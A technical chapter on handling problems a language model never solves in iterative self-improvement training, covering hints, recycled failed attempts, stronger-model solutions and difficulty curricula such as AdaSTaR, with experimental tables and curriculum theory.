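A *never-solved problem* is one with no accepted draw within the draw limit. In the 300-problem example, every way of dividing 2,400 draws left at least 80 problems unsolved. For each of these, a developer can give the model a hint, salvage part of a failed attempt, train on answers that failed the check, get a solution from a stronger model or a person, or leave the problem for a later round. The right choice depends on why the draws failed.

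### Finding out why every draw failed

All the samples drawn for a problem can fail because successes are rare, because the problem is beyond the model, because the reference answer is wrong, or because the verifier rejects correct answers. Drawing more samples helps only when successes are rare.

The more a developer samples, the more likely it is that a problem the model still hasn't solved is faulty. If 2% of the 300 problems, two in each group, have a wrong reference answer, they make up about 6% of the never-solved problems after eight draws per problem and 12% after 80. After 400 draws their share is 77%, because by then the model has solved nearly all the sound problems.

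The verifier is worth checking first, since one fault in it can affect many problems. For programming tasks, the developer can run solutions known to be correct through the tests. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) reports this check on 257 problems with automatically generated tests. On 34 of them, the pass rate of supposedly correct solutions fell by more than 25 percentage points under the new tests, and on 20 it fell by more than 50. The cause could be a bad test, a problem with several valid outputs, or a solution wrongly recorded as correct. For mathematics, the developer can check the verifier by reading some of the rejected draws.

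*Klear-Reasoner* (2025) handles flawed tests more crudely, by filtering out programming problems with a low estimated pass@16. In reinforcement learning, this improved results on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition programming problems. But hard problems with sound tests also have a low pass@16, so in filtered fine-tuning the same rule could remove the problems the developer wants to keep.

To check the reference answer, the developer can have a stronger model attempt the problem several times. If its attempts agree with each other but not with the reference, the reference is suspect. If they match the reference, the developer also has a solution to train on. Zhong, Ding and colleagues did something similar in *Better, Faster* (2026) with MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions. They kept about 9,300 training questions for which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had reached the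 recorded answer. They used 1,000 of these for initial training and had Qwen2.5-7B answer each of the others ten times. It got more than 500 of them wrong on all ten attempts.

On most of these 500 questions, the model probably keeps choosing a wrong option rather than guessing. With four options, ten random guesses would all be wrong only 5.6% of the time, so a model that guessed on every question would leave about 470 of the 8,300 unsolved. Qwen2.5-7B answered 62% of the test questions correctly after its initial training and still left more than 500 unsolved. Further draws might eventually produce the right letter, but the reasoning before it would often be poor.

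Distinguishing a problem the model rarely solves from one it can't solve is harder, and there is no sharp line between them. One test is to give the model the first part of a correct solution and let it finish. If it needs only a small part, it can probably solve the problem on its own. If it fails even when given most of the solution, sampling more attempts from scratch is unlikely to help.

### Showing the model the answer

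Zelikman and colleagues named their use of hints *rationalization*:

1. The model attempts the problem without help.
2. If it fails, the developer puts the correct answer in the prompt and asks for reasoning that leads to it.
3. The verifier checks that the new draw ends in the correct answer.
4. The developer deletes the hint and trains the model on the reasoning as if it had needed no help.

Write $r$ for the reasoning, $x$ for the problem and $y$ for the reference answer. Ordinary rejection sampling produces reasoning from the distribution

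$$p(r\mid x,y)=\frac{p(r\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,r)}{p(y\mid x)}.$$

Rejection sampling draws from the distribution of the model's own solutions that reach the correct answer. The average number of draws per correct solution is one divided by the pass rate, so a hard problem needs many. Putting the answer in the prompt as a hint is meant to replace these with a single draw. But this only approximates the original distribution, and the model may write reasoning that would never have led to the answer without the hint.

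In 2022, Zelikman and colleagues tested hints on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday situations, hints raised accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5% and the share of training questions with a kept answer from about 70% to 87%. On GSM8K, accuracy rose only from 10.1% to 10.7%. This result is weak evidence about hints in mathematics, because GPT-J could rarely write a passing solution even when the prompt contained the answer, so hints supplied kept answers for only 0.5% of the training problems, or about 37.

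The main risk of giving the model the reference answer as a hint is that the model can copy it, which makes the verifier nearly useless. Zelikman and colleagues found circular arguments among the kept answers, in which the model named a property the answer should have and asserted, without further argument, that the correct option had it. If the reference answer is wrong, a hint is worse than doing nothing, because the model learns to argue for a false result.

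A developer can restore part of the check by cutting off the end of the hinted reasoning and having the model complete it several times without the hint. If the reasoning leads to the answer, most completions should reach it. This won't catch reasoning that gives the answer away early, so the developer should also read a sample of the hinted reasoning.

Sampling at a higher temperature is an alternative to hints, but Zelikman and colleagues found that it made the model worse than using no hints, and that more samples reached the right answer through wrong reasoning. Two years later, Tong and colleagues sampled successfully at a temperature of 1.6, though with a specialised mathematics model. Later results with hints are also mixed, and Koh and colleagues turned them off for mathematics in *AdaSTaR*.

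### Giving more help than the answer

Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*, compared answer hints with three stronger kinds of help. They named the overall method Guided Self-Improvement. The model gets one of the following:

- **The answer**, as in rationalization.
- **A worked solution**, which the model uses as a guide for writing its own.
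- **Feedback** on its failed attempt from a stronger model, Llama3-70B-Instruct, which also sees the reference solution.
- **A partial solution**, from which the model continues. After each failure it gets more of the steps.

The experiment used 10,000 training problems from GSM8K, MATH and AQuA, a multiple-choice algebra set. The first of four rounds used human-written solutions, and the other three used eight sampled solutions per problem. If fewer than half of the samples for a problem were correct, the model made up to eight more attempts with help. The experiment therefore measures the effect of helping with hard problems in general, not only with never-solved ones.

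The baselines were the plain loop and a version with up to 64 or 128 extra unaided draws on the same hard problems. The table gives mean accuracy on the three test sets that match the training data. The figures for draws and coverage are for Llama3-8B.

| Method | Draws | Coverage | Llama3-8B | Llama2-7B | Mistral-7B | DeepSeekMath-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 240,000 | 68.6% | 36.9 | 21.5 | 25.2 | 52.2 |
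| Up to 64 extra draws | 850,000 | 86.4% | 38.2 | 23.7 | 28.2 | 54.0 |
| Up to 128 extra draws | 1,260,000 | 88.7% | 37.6 | 23.8 | 28.3 | 52.4 |
| Answer | 310,000 | 98.5% | 38.7 | 23.4 | 28.1 | 53.8 |
| Worked solution | 290,000 | 99.8% | 39.1 | 24.3 | 29.1 | 53.7 |
| Feedback | 310,000 | 97.3% | 39.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 | 55.7 |
| Partial solution | 320,000 | 90.2% | 41.6 | 25.9 | 31.2 | 55.0 |

Answer hints did about as well as 64 extra draws while using a third to a half of the total sampling. Partial solutions worked best for three of the four models, and feedback worked best for the fourth.

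Coverage doesn't explain these differences. With Llama3-8B, partial solutions covered only slightly more problems than 128 extra draws, but accuracy was four points higher. Worked solutions covered nearly every problem but led to lower accuracy than partial ones. Ding and colleagues found that a model with a full solution in its prompt tends to skip steps, and training on those answers may teach it to skip steps elsewhere. A partial solution starts the answer with sound human-written steps and leaves the model to work out the rest.

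The smaller differences may be noise. Going from 64 to 128 extra unaided draws lowered DeepSeekMath-7B's score on MATH from 33.1% to 25.8%, and Llama3-8B's from 14.4% to 9.7%. The test has 5,000 problems, so the choice of problems can't explain drops this large. If more unaided draws can change a score that much, a gap of one or two points between two kinds of help is weak evidence that one is better.

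Answer hints may also need a capable model. In a separate comparison, they raised the average score of the 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder by 0.6 points over the plain loop, and that of the 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama by 3.3. Partial solutions raised the scores by 3.4 and 5.2 points, respectively. The two models come from different families, so size may not be the only reason for the difference.

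The draw counts don't include everything these methods require. Feedback requires calls to a 70-billion-parameter model, and partial solutions require a correct solution that the developer can divide into steps. A developer who has such solutions could also train on them directly, but the table doesn't include that option for comparison.

### Recycling failed attempts

A failed attempt sometimes reaches the right answer and then abandons it. Zhong and colleagues use such attempts in HSIR, a method for models that reason at length. The part of HSIR that recycles failed attempts, VeriExit, works as follows:

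1. Search each failed draw for a step that explicitly states the reference answer, such as "the answer is D".
2. Cut the reasoning off after that step and insert the marker that ends it.
3. Have the model write a final answer five times, and keep the correct ones.

For nearly 70% of the never-solved MedQA questions, the model mentioned the right answer in at least one draw. VeriExit skips the other questions, so it doesn't help with them. VeriExit took about an hour on eight A800 GPUs, roughly a quarter of the time needed to generate complete new answers, because the model only has to write the endings.

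The search can't detect whether the model had good reasons for the answer. In one example from the paper, the model considers a gout drug, identifies it as option C, and adds that perhaps the answer is D if the drug isn't among the options. Its final answer is C, which is wrong. VeriExit removes the text that follows the remark about D, producing a training example that ends in a guess. With only four options, a long and indecisive answer will often mention the right one by chance, so the 70% figure probably overstates how many of these questions the model nearly solved.

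Some of the other failures may come from the length limit. Zhong and colleagues stopped training draws at 2,048 tokens. On the MedQA test, with a limit of 4,096 tokens, the initially trained 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 1,779 tokens per answer. Many of its training draws were therefore probably cut off, and raising the limit might have recovered some of them without recycling.

HSIR also has a second part, which removes correct answers with repetitive reasoning. Zhong and colleagues tested the parts separately on Qwen2.5-1.5B after one round:

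| Training data | MedQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| All accepted draws | 41.6 | 69.8 |
| With answer hints added | 41.6 | 69.3 |
| With recycled attempts added | 44.5 | 70.7 |
| Repetitive answers removed | 42.7 | 71.3 |
| Both parts of HSIR | 45.3 | 71.7 |

Recycling added 2.8 points on MedQA, while answer hints added nothing. The gain is about twice the standard error of a single score on the 1,273 test questions. Recycled answers are shorter, which may account for part of the gain. The method recycled failed draws from all problems, as in Guided Self-Improvement, so the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit for problems the model never solved.

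Over three rounds, HSIR averaged 71.3% across three Qwen2.5 models and both datasets, compared with 69.7% for training on all accepted draws. The largest model gained more on MedQA, scoring 68.7% with HSIR and 65.3% without it.

### Training on answers that failed the check

The developer could also skip the check for never-solved problems and train on the failed answers. If the model wrote them itself, this does nothing on average at the first training step:

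$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\sum_y\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

If the model never solves a problem, all its answers are failures, so training on the failures means training on everything it writes. This pushes up every answer in proportion to how often the model already writes it, which changes nothing because the probabilities must add up to one. Any useful signal must come from a different model's answers or from a way of selecting the good parts of the failed ones.

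The best evidence for training on failed answers comes from a study in which a much stronger model wrote the answers. In *OpenCodeReasoning*, Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-R1 write about 446,000 answers to competition programming problems, of which 151,000 passed the tests. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct separately on the passing answers and on an equal number that failed every test. The model scored 47.0% on LiveCodeBench when trained on the passing answers, 52.3% when trained on the failing ones, and 54.1% when trained on all 446,000.

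Ahmad and colleagues found that the failing answers came from harder problems, so the verifier had removed many of the hard problems along with the errors. In this case, losing the hard problems seems to have mattered more than removing the errors. But the comparison changes both difficulty and correctness, so it can't show that wrong answers are harmless. A fairer test would compare passing and failing answers to the same problems. On a second benchmark, CodeContests, the two sets gave nearly equal results, at 15.3% and 15.5%.

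Other results from strong source models also suggest that filtering by correctness matters less than expected. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on sets of 31,600 long answers and tested the models on mathematics, programming and science. None of the answer filters they tried gave a significant improvement. Du and colleagues had found the same with 50 examples.

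Results differ for repairing real software. *Co-PatcheR* (2025) reports that training on wrong answers harmed its small patching models. Its explanation is that models see a lot of mathematics in pretraining, so fine-tuning mainly needs to teach them a reasoning style, but they see less software patching and have to learn the content from the fine-tuning data.

A failed attempt at a software task can still contain many useful steps. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, keep the useful steps by having a critic model label each one as good, unnecessary or harmful. Training then uses the loss

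$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_t w_t\,\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid\text{everything before step }t),$$

where $a_t$ is the agent's action at step $t$. The weight $w_t$ is 0 for a harmful step and 1 for any other. The harmful steps stay in the text, so the model can learn to recover from a mistake without learning to make it. The idea of using partly correct answers is older. *Learning Math Reasoning from Self-Sampled Correct and Partially-Correct Solutions* (2022) already extended a growing store of correct programs with partly correct ones.

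Slinko and colleagues used 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed attempts from the SWE-smith collection to train Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter model. They tested it seven times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports.

| Training data | Tasks solved per run | Tasks solved at least once in seven runs |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts only | 30.9% | 45.8% |
| Failed attempts only | 27.7% | 42.2% |
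| Both, every step | 28.5% | 43.8% |
| Both, without harmful steps in failed attempts | 32.2% | 45.8% |
| Both, without harmful steps in any attempt | 29.4% | 41.2% |

Adding complete failed attempts made the model worse, but leaving out their harmful steps made it 1.3 points better than ordinary filtering did (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.3). The model became more reliable on tasks it could already solve sometimes, but the share of tasks it solved at least once didn't change. Developers want data on never-solved problems to increase that share.

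The experiment also doesn't compare using the failed attempts with using additional successful ones. The SWE-smith collection has about 25,000 attempts, 39% of them successful, so the researchers could have nearly doubled the number of successes instead.

The critic, Claude 4 Sonnet, cost $660 for 5,000 attempts, or about 13 cents each. On 444 steps labeled by humans, it flagged only 28% of the harmful ones, and 60% of the steps it flagged were harmful. These errors may explain why removing flagged steps from successful attempts lowered the score. *SWE-Lego* (2026) describes a cheaper rule that searches the terminal output for error messages and leaves out the actions that caused them, unless the errors appear when the agent reproduces a bug or runs tests. This rule improved a model trained on selected expert attempts by over two points, so removing mistakes from good attempts can work if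 the developer identifies them reliably.

### Using someone else's solution

A correct solution from a person or a stronger model avoids most of these difficulties. Ding and colleagues added a human solution for every GSM8K problem that the model failed to solve. This gave higher accuracy than the plain loop for all four models and every number of draws they tried. Accuracy in the plain loop plateaued after the third round, and the added solutions raised the plateau.

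Part of the gain may come from using any human-written solutions at all, since the plain loop used none after the first round. Adding human solutions for problems the model had already solved would test this. The result also seems to conflict with Tong and colleagues' finding that adding one answer for each missing hard problem hardly helped. Dataset size could explain the difference, because one added solution per unsolved problem makes up a large part of a dataset built from a few draws per problem, but very little of one with 590,000 answers.

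In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, training on a stronger model's solutions worked better than HSIR fine-tuning on medical questions but worse on arithmetic. Qwen2.5-7B scored 74.0% on MedQA after training on one DeepSeek-R1 solution for every question, compared with 68.7% after three rounds of HSIR. On GSM8K, it scored 87.8% with DeepSeek-R1's solutions and 91.4% with HSIR. The model may have lacked medical knowledge that its own answers couldn't supply, but already known enough arithmetic to learn from itself. The two methods also work in sequence. A 3-billion-parameter model reached 58.7% on MedQA with DeepSeek-R1's solutions, and one round of HSIR after that raised its score to 63.7%.

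The model with the best benchmark scores isn't always the best teacher. Guha and colleagues found that QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1 despite scoring lower. A stronger model also never solves some problems. In Ahmad and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-R1 solved only 37% of the hard LiveCodeBench problems on average.

A learner may also reach situations that never occur in a stronger model's solutions, especially in long software tasks. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) addresses this by having the learner start the task and a stronger model take over partway. Training uses only the stronger model's steps, and only from attempts that pass the tests. With about 5,000 attempts, a 32-billion-parameter learner scored 33% on one measure, against 30.7% for the published SWE-smith model, and 40.0% against 40.2% on another.

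### Leaving the problem for a later round

The option that takes the least compute is to wait, because training on other problems may make the unsolved one solvable. In Zelikman and colleagues' addition task, the model trained without hints learned to add short numbers first and longer ones later, with each length building on the one before. When problems build on each other like this, sampling a few new solutions to each unsolved problem every round is enough to detect when it becomes solvable.

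Waiting is less promising when the problems are unrelated to each other, or when the model keeps giving the same wrong answer. A developer should still keep these problems on file. *OpenMMReasoner* (2025), a recipe for models that reason about images and text, tested filtering out examples by difficulty, as estimated from earlier draws. This lowered performance, which the paper attributes to less variety in the answers.

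### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Cause | How to recognise it | What to try first | Main caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verifier rejects right answers | Known-correct solutions fail, or rejected answers mean the same as the reference | Fix the verifier and recheck the stored draws | New draws are a waste until then |
| The reference answer is wrong | A stronger model repeatedly reaches a different answer | Correct the reference or remove the problem | Hints would teach the model to defend the error |
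| Draws run out of space | Many draws end before giving a result | Raise the length limit | Longer draws cost more |
| The model rarely solves the problem | A larger batch has a success, or the model can finish from a short partial solution | Draw more, or give partial solutions if they exist | Answer hints save draws but weaken the check |
| The model finds the answer and abandons it | Failed reasoning contains the reference answer | Recycle the attempt | With few options, the match may be chance |
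| A long software task fails despite many good steps | A critic or the terminal output points to a few harmful steps | Train on the other steps | The model may become more reliable without solving new tasks |
| The problem is beyond the model | It fails even with most of a solution in the prompt | Use a stronger model's or a person's solution, or wait for a later round | The stronger model may fail too |

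## Changing the mix of difficulty from round to round

Leaving an unsolved problem for a later round helps only if the model solves it then. If a developer samples every problem equally often in every round, easy problems still supply most of the training set, and their share can grow even as the model improves. The published remedies seem to conflict, since some sample hard problems more often and others start with easy ones.

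### Why repeating the loop doesn't remove the skew

Training on kept answers raises pass rates unevenly. We can see this by applying the toy model, in which each problem has its own parameter, to the 300-problem example. We set the learning rate so that the pass rate on middling problems rises from 0.3 to 0.55 in the first round. After three rounds of equal sampling, the pass rate is 0.96 on easy problems, 0.90 on middling ones and only 0.012 on hard ones. Eight draws per problem then yield about 1,500 correct answers instead of 968, but the hard group's share falls from 0.8% to 0.6%, even though the model has improved on every group. Unlike the toy model, real models share parameters between problems, so progress on middling problems may also help with hard ones.

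Koh and colleagues measured the skew over many rounds. In the first ten rounds on ARC-C, a set of science questions, they trained on hard questions once or twice and on easy ones 10 to 13 times. They also sorted the questions in six datasets into quarters by how often they trained on them. Three rounds later, an average of 72.4% of the least-used quarter and 91.2% of the most-used quarter were still in the same quarter. If each round reshuffled the questions at random, both figures would be 25%. If the counts are cumulative, part of this persistence is automatic, because a question used often in early rounds keeps its lead.

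Guo, Xi and colleagues (2025) found in *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing* that the skew grew over five rounds. They trained vision-language models on about 7,200 geometry problems, which they had sorted into five difficulty levels of roughly similar size using 64 draws per problem. The easiest level supplied 51.1% of the kept answers and the hardest almost none. Over the rounds, problems that the model always solved took up more of the training set, and problems that it solved one time in four took up less. Some of this shift reflects improvement, since a problem moves from the second group to the first when the model learns to solve it reliably.

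The change in answer length looks less like progress. In the first round, the hardest problems had the longest kept answers. By the fifth, those answers had shrunk by 56.5%, to an average of 136 tokens, and were shorter than at any other difficulty level. Some kept answers had fewer than ten tokens and no reasoning. The collection includes multiple-choice questions, where a guess can pass the verifier, so the loop may have been training the model to guess on hard problems.

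### A queue for choosing the next problems

AdaSTaR, Koh and colleagues' method, corrects the skew toward easy problems by choosing which problems to sample in each round. It records when the model last attempted each problem and the model's pass rate at that time.

1. Sort the problems by the round of the last attempt, oldest first. If two problems tie, the one with the lower pass rate goes first.
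2. Take problems from the front of the queue, sample answers and check them, until the kept answers fill the training set for this round.
3. Train the model and note its training accuracy, $\alpha$.
4. If the round went through $m$ problems, update the records of only the first $m\alpha^2$. The rest keep their old records.

Sorting problems by when they were last attempted, rather than when they were last used in training, stops unsolvable ones from blocking the queue. A problem the model fails to solve also moves to the back once its record changes.

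Step 4 is the curriculum. If a round goes through 1,000 problems with a training accuracy of 0.5, only 250 records change, and the other 750 problems return to the front of the queue for the next round. With an accuracy of 0.9, 810 records change and 190 problems return. Because harder problems come first among those with the same last attempt, the returning problems are mostly the easier ones. A weak model therefore repeats many easy problems, and fewer as its accuracy rises. This takes no extra sampling, but the difficulty estimates are coarse because two draws per problem can only give a pass rate of 0, 0.5 or 1.

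The experiments used Llama 3.2 3B for five datasets and Qwen 2.5 3B for GSM8K, where none of the looping methods improved the Llama model. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for a plain loop, AdaSTaR and three altered versions. The last row gives the standard deviation of how often training used each problem, so a lower number means training used the problems more evenly.

| Dataset | Plain loop | AdaSTaR | Without step 4 | Sorted by last attempt only | Sorted by pass rate first |
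|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-C | 73.2 | 73.8 | 72.0 | 73.6 | 72.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 74.6 | 78.0 | 74.4 | 74.6 | 74.8 |
| CLadder (causal reasoning) | 94.2 | 95.6 | 52.4 | 93.4 | 67.8 |
| ANLI (language inference) | 64.8 | 66.8 | 65.8 | 64.0 | 64.4 |
| GSM8K | 77.0 | 77.0 | 75.4 | 76.8 | 77.0 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 71.5 | 75.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 72.0 |
| Mean | 75.9 | 77.8 | 68.3 | 75.9 | 71.4 |
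| Unevenness of training | 1.72 | 1.45 | 1.44 | 1.65 | 1.73 |

AdaSTaR had the best accuracy on all six datasets, though it tied on GSM8K, and its lead over the best competing loop was at most two points. Most of these differences could be noise, because all runs used a single random seed and the SVAMP test has only 300 problems. But nearly all of them favor AdaSTaR, which is stronger evidence than any single difference.

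Removing step 4, the curriculum, lowered mean accuracy by 9.5 points, but about three quarters of that drop comes from CLadder. Several baselines also stayed at 53% or 54% on CLadder, so runs there seem either to improve a lot or to barely improve, and one run that barely improved is weak evidence about the curriculum. On the other five datasets, removing step 4 lowered the mean by 2.7 points, to slightly below that of the plain loop. Training was about as even without step 4 as with it, so evenness alone doesn't explain AdaSTaR's gain.

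AdaSTaR also used 58.6% less training compute on average than the most accurate competing loop on each dataset, counting compute up to each method's best round. The reduction ranged from 19.2% on CLadder to 93.7% on GSM8K, and without GSM8K the average would be about 52%. In a summary of the work, Koh and colleagues note that the models overfit after their best round, so a developer needs a validation set to know when to stop.

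Much of the compute saving may come from stopping early in step 2 rather than from the order of the queue. The plain loop samples answers to every problem, then throws away those that don't fit in the training set. In the first round it keeps only 320 answers from GSM8K's 7,473 training problems. The baselines don't include a plain loop that takes problems in random order and stops at 320, which would show how much the queue saves. AdaSTaR also doesn't always save compute. With Qwen 2.5 3B on ARC-C, it scored 85.0% against 84.6% for the best competing loop and used more than twice the compute.

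Koh and colleagues added the curriculum because favouring hard problems let in more faulty reasoning. They had GPT-4o check 100 kept answers per method on each of four datasets. The version without step 4 had 9% more false positives on average than the plain loop. In one false positive, the problem describes a block with six houses and 24 pieces of mail. The model misread this as six blocks, but still divided 24 by six and got the right answer. The check covered only the plain loop and the version without step 4, so it shows the problem but not whether the curriculum solves it.

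### Rebalancing the kept answers in every round

AdaSTaR changes which problems the model attempts. Guo and colleagues instead sampled every problem in every round and tested four ways of rebalancing the results:

- **Clipping** keeps at most four correct answers per problem.
- **Padding** repeats each solved problem's correct answers until it has as many training examples as it had draws.
- **Extra draws** gives each problem one more draw for every draw that failed.
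- **Guided draws** splits a correct answer to a rarely solved problem into four steps and has the model continue from different points.

The table gives the mean accuracy after five rounds on three tests, one with geometry problems like those in the training set and two with other visual mathematics problems.

| Model and draws per problem | Plain loop | Clipping | Padding | Extra draws | Guided draws |
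|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, 8 | 41.0 | 41.8 | 42.8 | 42.5 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, 16 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 43.9 |
| InternVL2.5-4B, 8 | 48.3 | 49.4 | 50.0 | 49.1 | 50.8 |
| InternVL2.5-4B, 16 | 49.6 | 47.9 | 51.9 | 49.1 | 50.0 |
| Mean | 45.1 | 45.4 | 46.7 | 45.7 | 46.8 |

Padding and guided draws each gained 1.7 points on average, and the other two strategies gained less than one. The abstract gives a larger average gain, 3.86 points, which matches the result of picking the best strategy in each of the four settings and counting only the geometry test.

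The padding result is the most useful one for a developer with a fixed budget, because padding needs no extra draws. Padding repeats answers until every solved problem has the same number, which gives each one the same total weight. With Qwen2-VL-7B and 16 draws, it cut the easiest level's share of the training set from 51.1% to 24.8% and raised the hardest level's from 1.5% to 6.6%. The hardest level stayed well below a fifth because padding can't add unsolved problems. Padding also makes the training set larger, so the model takes more update steps in each round, which may explain some of the gain.

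Giving hard problems even more weight didn't help. On the same model, repeating answers in proportion to the fail rate gave 41.7%, compared with 42.3% for padding. Dropping every problem that the model always solved gave 41.3%, about the same as the plain loop. These gaps are small, but they are consistent with the modest difference Tong and colleagues found between equal quotas and quotas proportional to the fail rate.

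Some of the strategies also increased guessing. Among Qwen2-VL-7B's wrong answers on the geometry test, 36 had no reasoning under the plain loop, compared with 182 under clipping, 153 under guided draws, 77 under extra draws and 34 under padding. InternVL2.5-4B rarely left out its reasoning under any strategy. In a related experiment, where the model corrected its own failed attempts, removing the kept answers that had no reasoning raised the mean score from 42.9% to 44.2%. A minimum-reasoning check is therefore worth adding to the verifier when answers are easy to guess.

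Guo and colleagues restarted from the original model in every round, which may have lowered all their scores. Koh and colleagues compared restarting with continuing from the previous round's model. Across their experiments, continuing raised the average accuracy of one version of the plain loop from 73.6% to 79.0% and used 16.4% less compute. The choice between restarting and continuing made more difference than the order of the queue.

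### Concentrating on problems the model sometimes solves

Another approach takes draws away from both ends of the difficulty range. In *HS-STaR*, Xiong, Xu and colleagues (2025) estimated Qwen2.5-3B's pass rate on each problem from 100 draws, then split the problems into easy, middle and hard groups at 12.5% and 87.5%. Training on only the middle group gave an average score 0.2 points higher than training on all the problems. Training on only the easy or only the hard group did much worse. Giving the middle group the entire sampling budget worked best.

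This result probably exaggerates the value of the middle group for filtered fine-tuning. The experiment used direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of right and wrong answers to the same problem. With eight sampled answers per problem, a problem with a pass rate of 1% or 99% rarely provides such a pair. Filtered fine-tuning also gets little training data from hard problems, but it gets plenty from easy ones.

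HS-STaR avoids the 100 draws by using a quick estimate:

1. Draw three answers to each problem and score their reasoning with a separate reward model.
2. Set aside problems with three correct answers and good enough reasoning as too easy. Set aside those with three wrong answers and poor reasoning as too hard.
3. Divide the remaining draws equally among the other problems.

With an average of eight samples per problem in each of three rounds, HS-STaR beat the best baseline by 1.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B, 1.8 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.2 points for DeepSeek-Math-7B.

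For the hardest problems, this rule can be worse than equal sampling. In the 300-problem example, drawing three answers per problem leaves 1,500 of the 2,400 draws. If the developer sorts by correctness alone, about 97 of the 100 hard problems count as too hard. The remaining draws go to about 93 problems: 63 middling, 27 easy and three hard. The hard group ends up with three or four correct answers, compared with eight under equal sampling. Using the reward model would give more draws to some hard problems whose failed attempts looked promising, but most would still get only three.

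Neglecting hard problems in this way makes sense only if progress on medium-difficulty problems later helps the model solve the hard ones. Xiong and colleagues used 7,500 new problems in every round, so their experiment doesn't follow the same hard problems over time.

### What theory says about an easy-to-hard order

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, work out conditions under which starting with easy problems should beat a fixed mix. They begin with the distribution of the training data after filtering. Let $q(x)$ be the share of problem $x$ in the collection, $p(x)$ its pass rate and $\bar p$ the average pass rate. An accepted answer $y$ then appears in the training data with probability

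$$D'(x,y)=\frac{q(x)\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\bar p}.$$

Summing over the accepted answers gives problem $x$ a share of $q(x)\,p(x)/\bar p$, which is the easy-problem bias in one formula.

The next step is a guarantee for one round. Suppose the model makes up to $m$ attempts at each problem and keeps the first correct one. Let $N$ be the number of kept answers and $|\Pi|$ the number of different models that training could produce, which the theory takes to be finite. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the new average pass rate satisfies

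$$V_{\text{new}}\;\ge\;1-\frac{\bar p_m}{p_{m,\min}}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $p_m=1-(1-p)^m$ is a problem's chance of at least one success. The fraction divides the average of this chance by its lowest value for any problem, so the hardest problem in the collection weakens the guarantee for the whole. In the 300-problem example, the fraction is about 40 with one draw per problem, 8.7 with eight and 1.5 with 80. More draws per problem improve the guarantee both by lowering this fraction and by raising $N$. If the model can't solve one of the problems at all, the fraction is infinite and the guarantee is empty.

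To follow several rounds, Liu and colleagues assume that all but a small fraction $\gamma$ of the problems have a pass rate of at least $c$ times the average. With one draw for each of $n$ problems, about $nV$ answers pass the check, where $V$ is the current average pass rate. Apart from a small correction, the guarantee for the next round becomes

$$F(V)=1-\gamma-\frac{C}{c\sqrt{nV}},$$

where $C$ depends on $|\Pi|$ and $\delta$. A better model has more of its answers accepted, so it gets more training data and a better guarantee for the next round.

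In a made-up example with $\gamma=0$ and $C/(c\sqrt n)=0.2$, a model that starts at a 30% pass rate is guaranteed to reach 63%, then 75%, then 77%, where the guarantee levels off. If the model starts at 4%, it has so few accepted answers that the guarantee falls to zero. If it starts at 90%, the guarantee is only 79%, so improvement isn't guaranteed. With four times as many problems per round, the guarantee levels off at 89% instead of 77%.

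The experiments with a single mix of problems broadly follow this pattern. On the easy problems from the DeepMind Mathematics dataset, three rounds raised Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct from 18.9% to 36.1% but lowered Qwen3-32B from 97.9% to 96.7%. On GSM8K, the two weakest models started at 3% and 6% and ended slightly lower. Qwen3-8B fell from 27.5% to 23.5% with 600 problems per round but rose to 30.7% with 2,400. Allowing up to 16 draws per problem raised the latter score to 32.9%.

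Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started at only 18.1% on GSM8K, while Zhong and colleagues reached 91.4% with a model of the same family and size. The setup apparently restricted the models in some way, so the useful range of starting accuracies may differ in ordinary training.

### Conditions for starting with easy problems

For the curriculum, Liu and colleagues divide the problems into levels and train on one level per round, from easiest to hardest. The baseline trains on an equal mix of all levels in every round, with the same number of problems. Comparing the two guarantees gives three main conditions for the curriculum to come out ahead:

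- **The gaps between levels are moderate.** If they are tiny, the order hardly matters. If they are large, the model moves to a level where almost none of its answers pass.
- **Each round has enough problems.** Below a critical number, the advantage disappears quickly.
- **The starting model is neither too weak nor too strong.** It needs enough correct answers to begin with and room to improve.

A higher guarantee doesn't mean higher accuracy, because either method may do much better than its guarantee. The theory also assumes that the ratio between the pass rates at neighbouring difficulty levels stays within a fixed range throughout training, so a large enough gain on easy problems always raises the pass rate on harder ones. This assumes an important part of what a curriculum is supposed to achieve. Developers mainly need to know whether it happens with real problems, which only experiments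 can show.

Liu and colleagues tested the conditions on a task where a small Llama model had to find the length of the shortest path through a network. The curriculum helped most when the pass rate fell by roughly 13% to 29% from the first level to the second, for example from 60% to between 52% and 42%. It began to beat the equal mix at about 2,000 to 3,000 problems per round. In the 300-problem example, the pass rate falls by a factor of three from easy to middling and by a factor of 30 from middling to hard. A developer with gaps that large would need to add intermediate levels before these results could apply.

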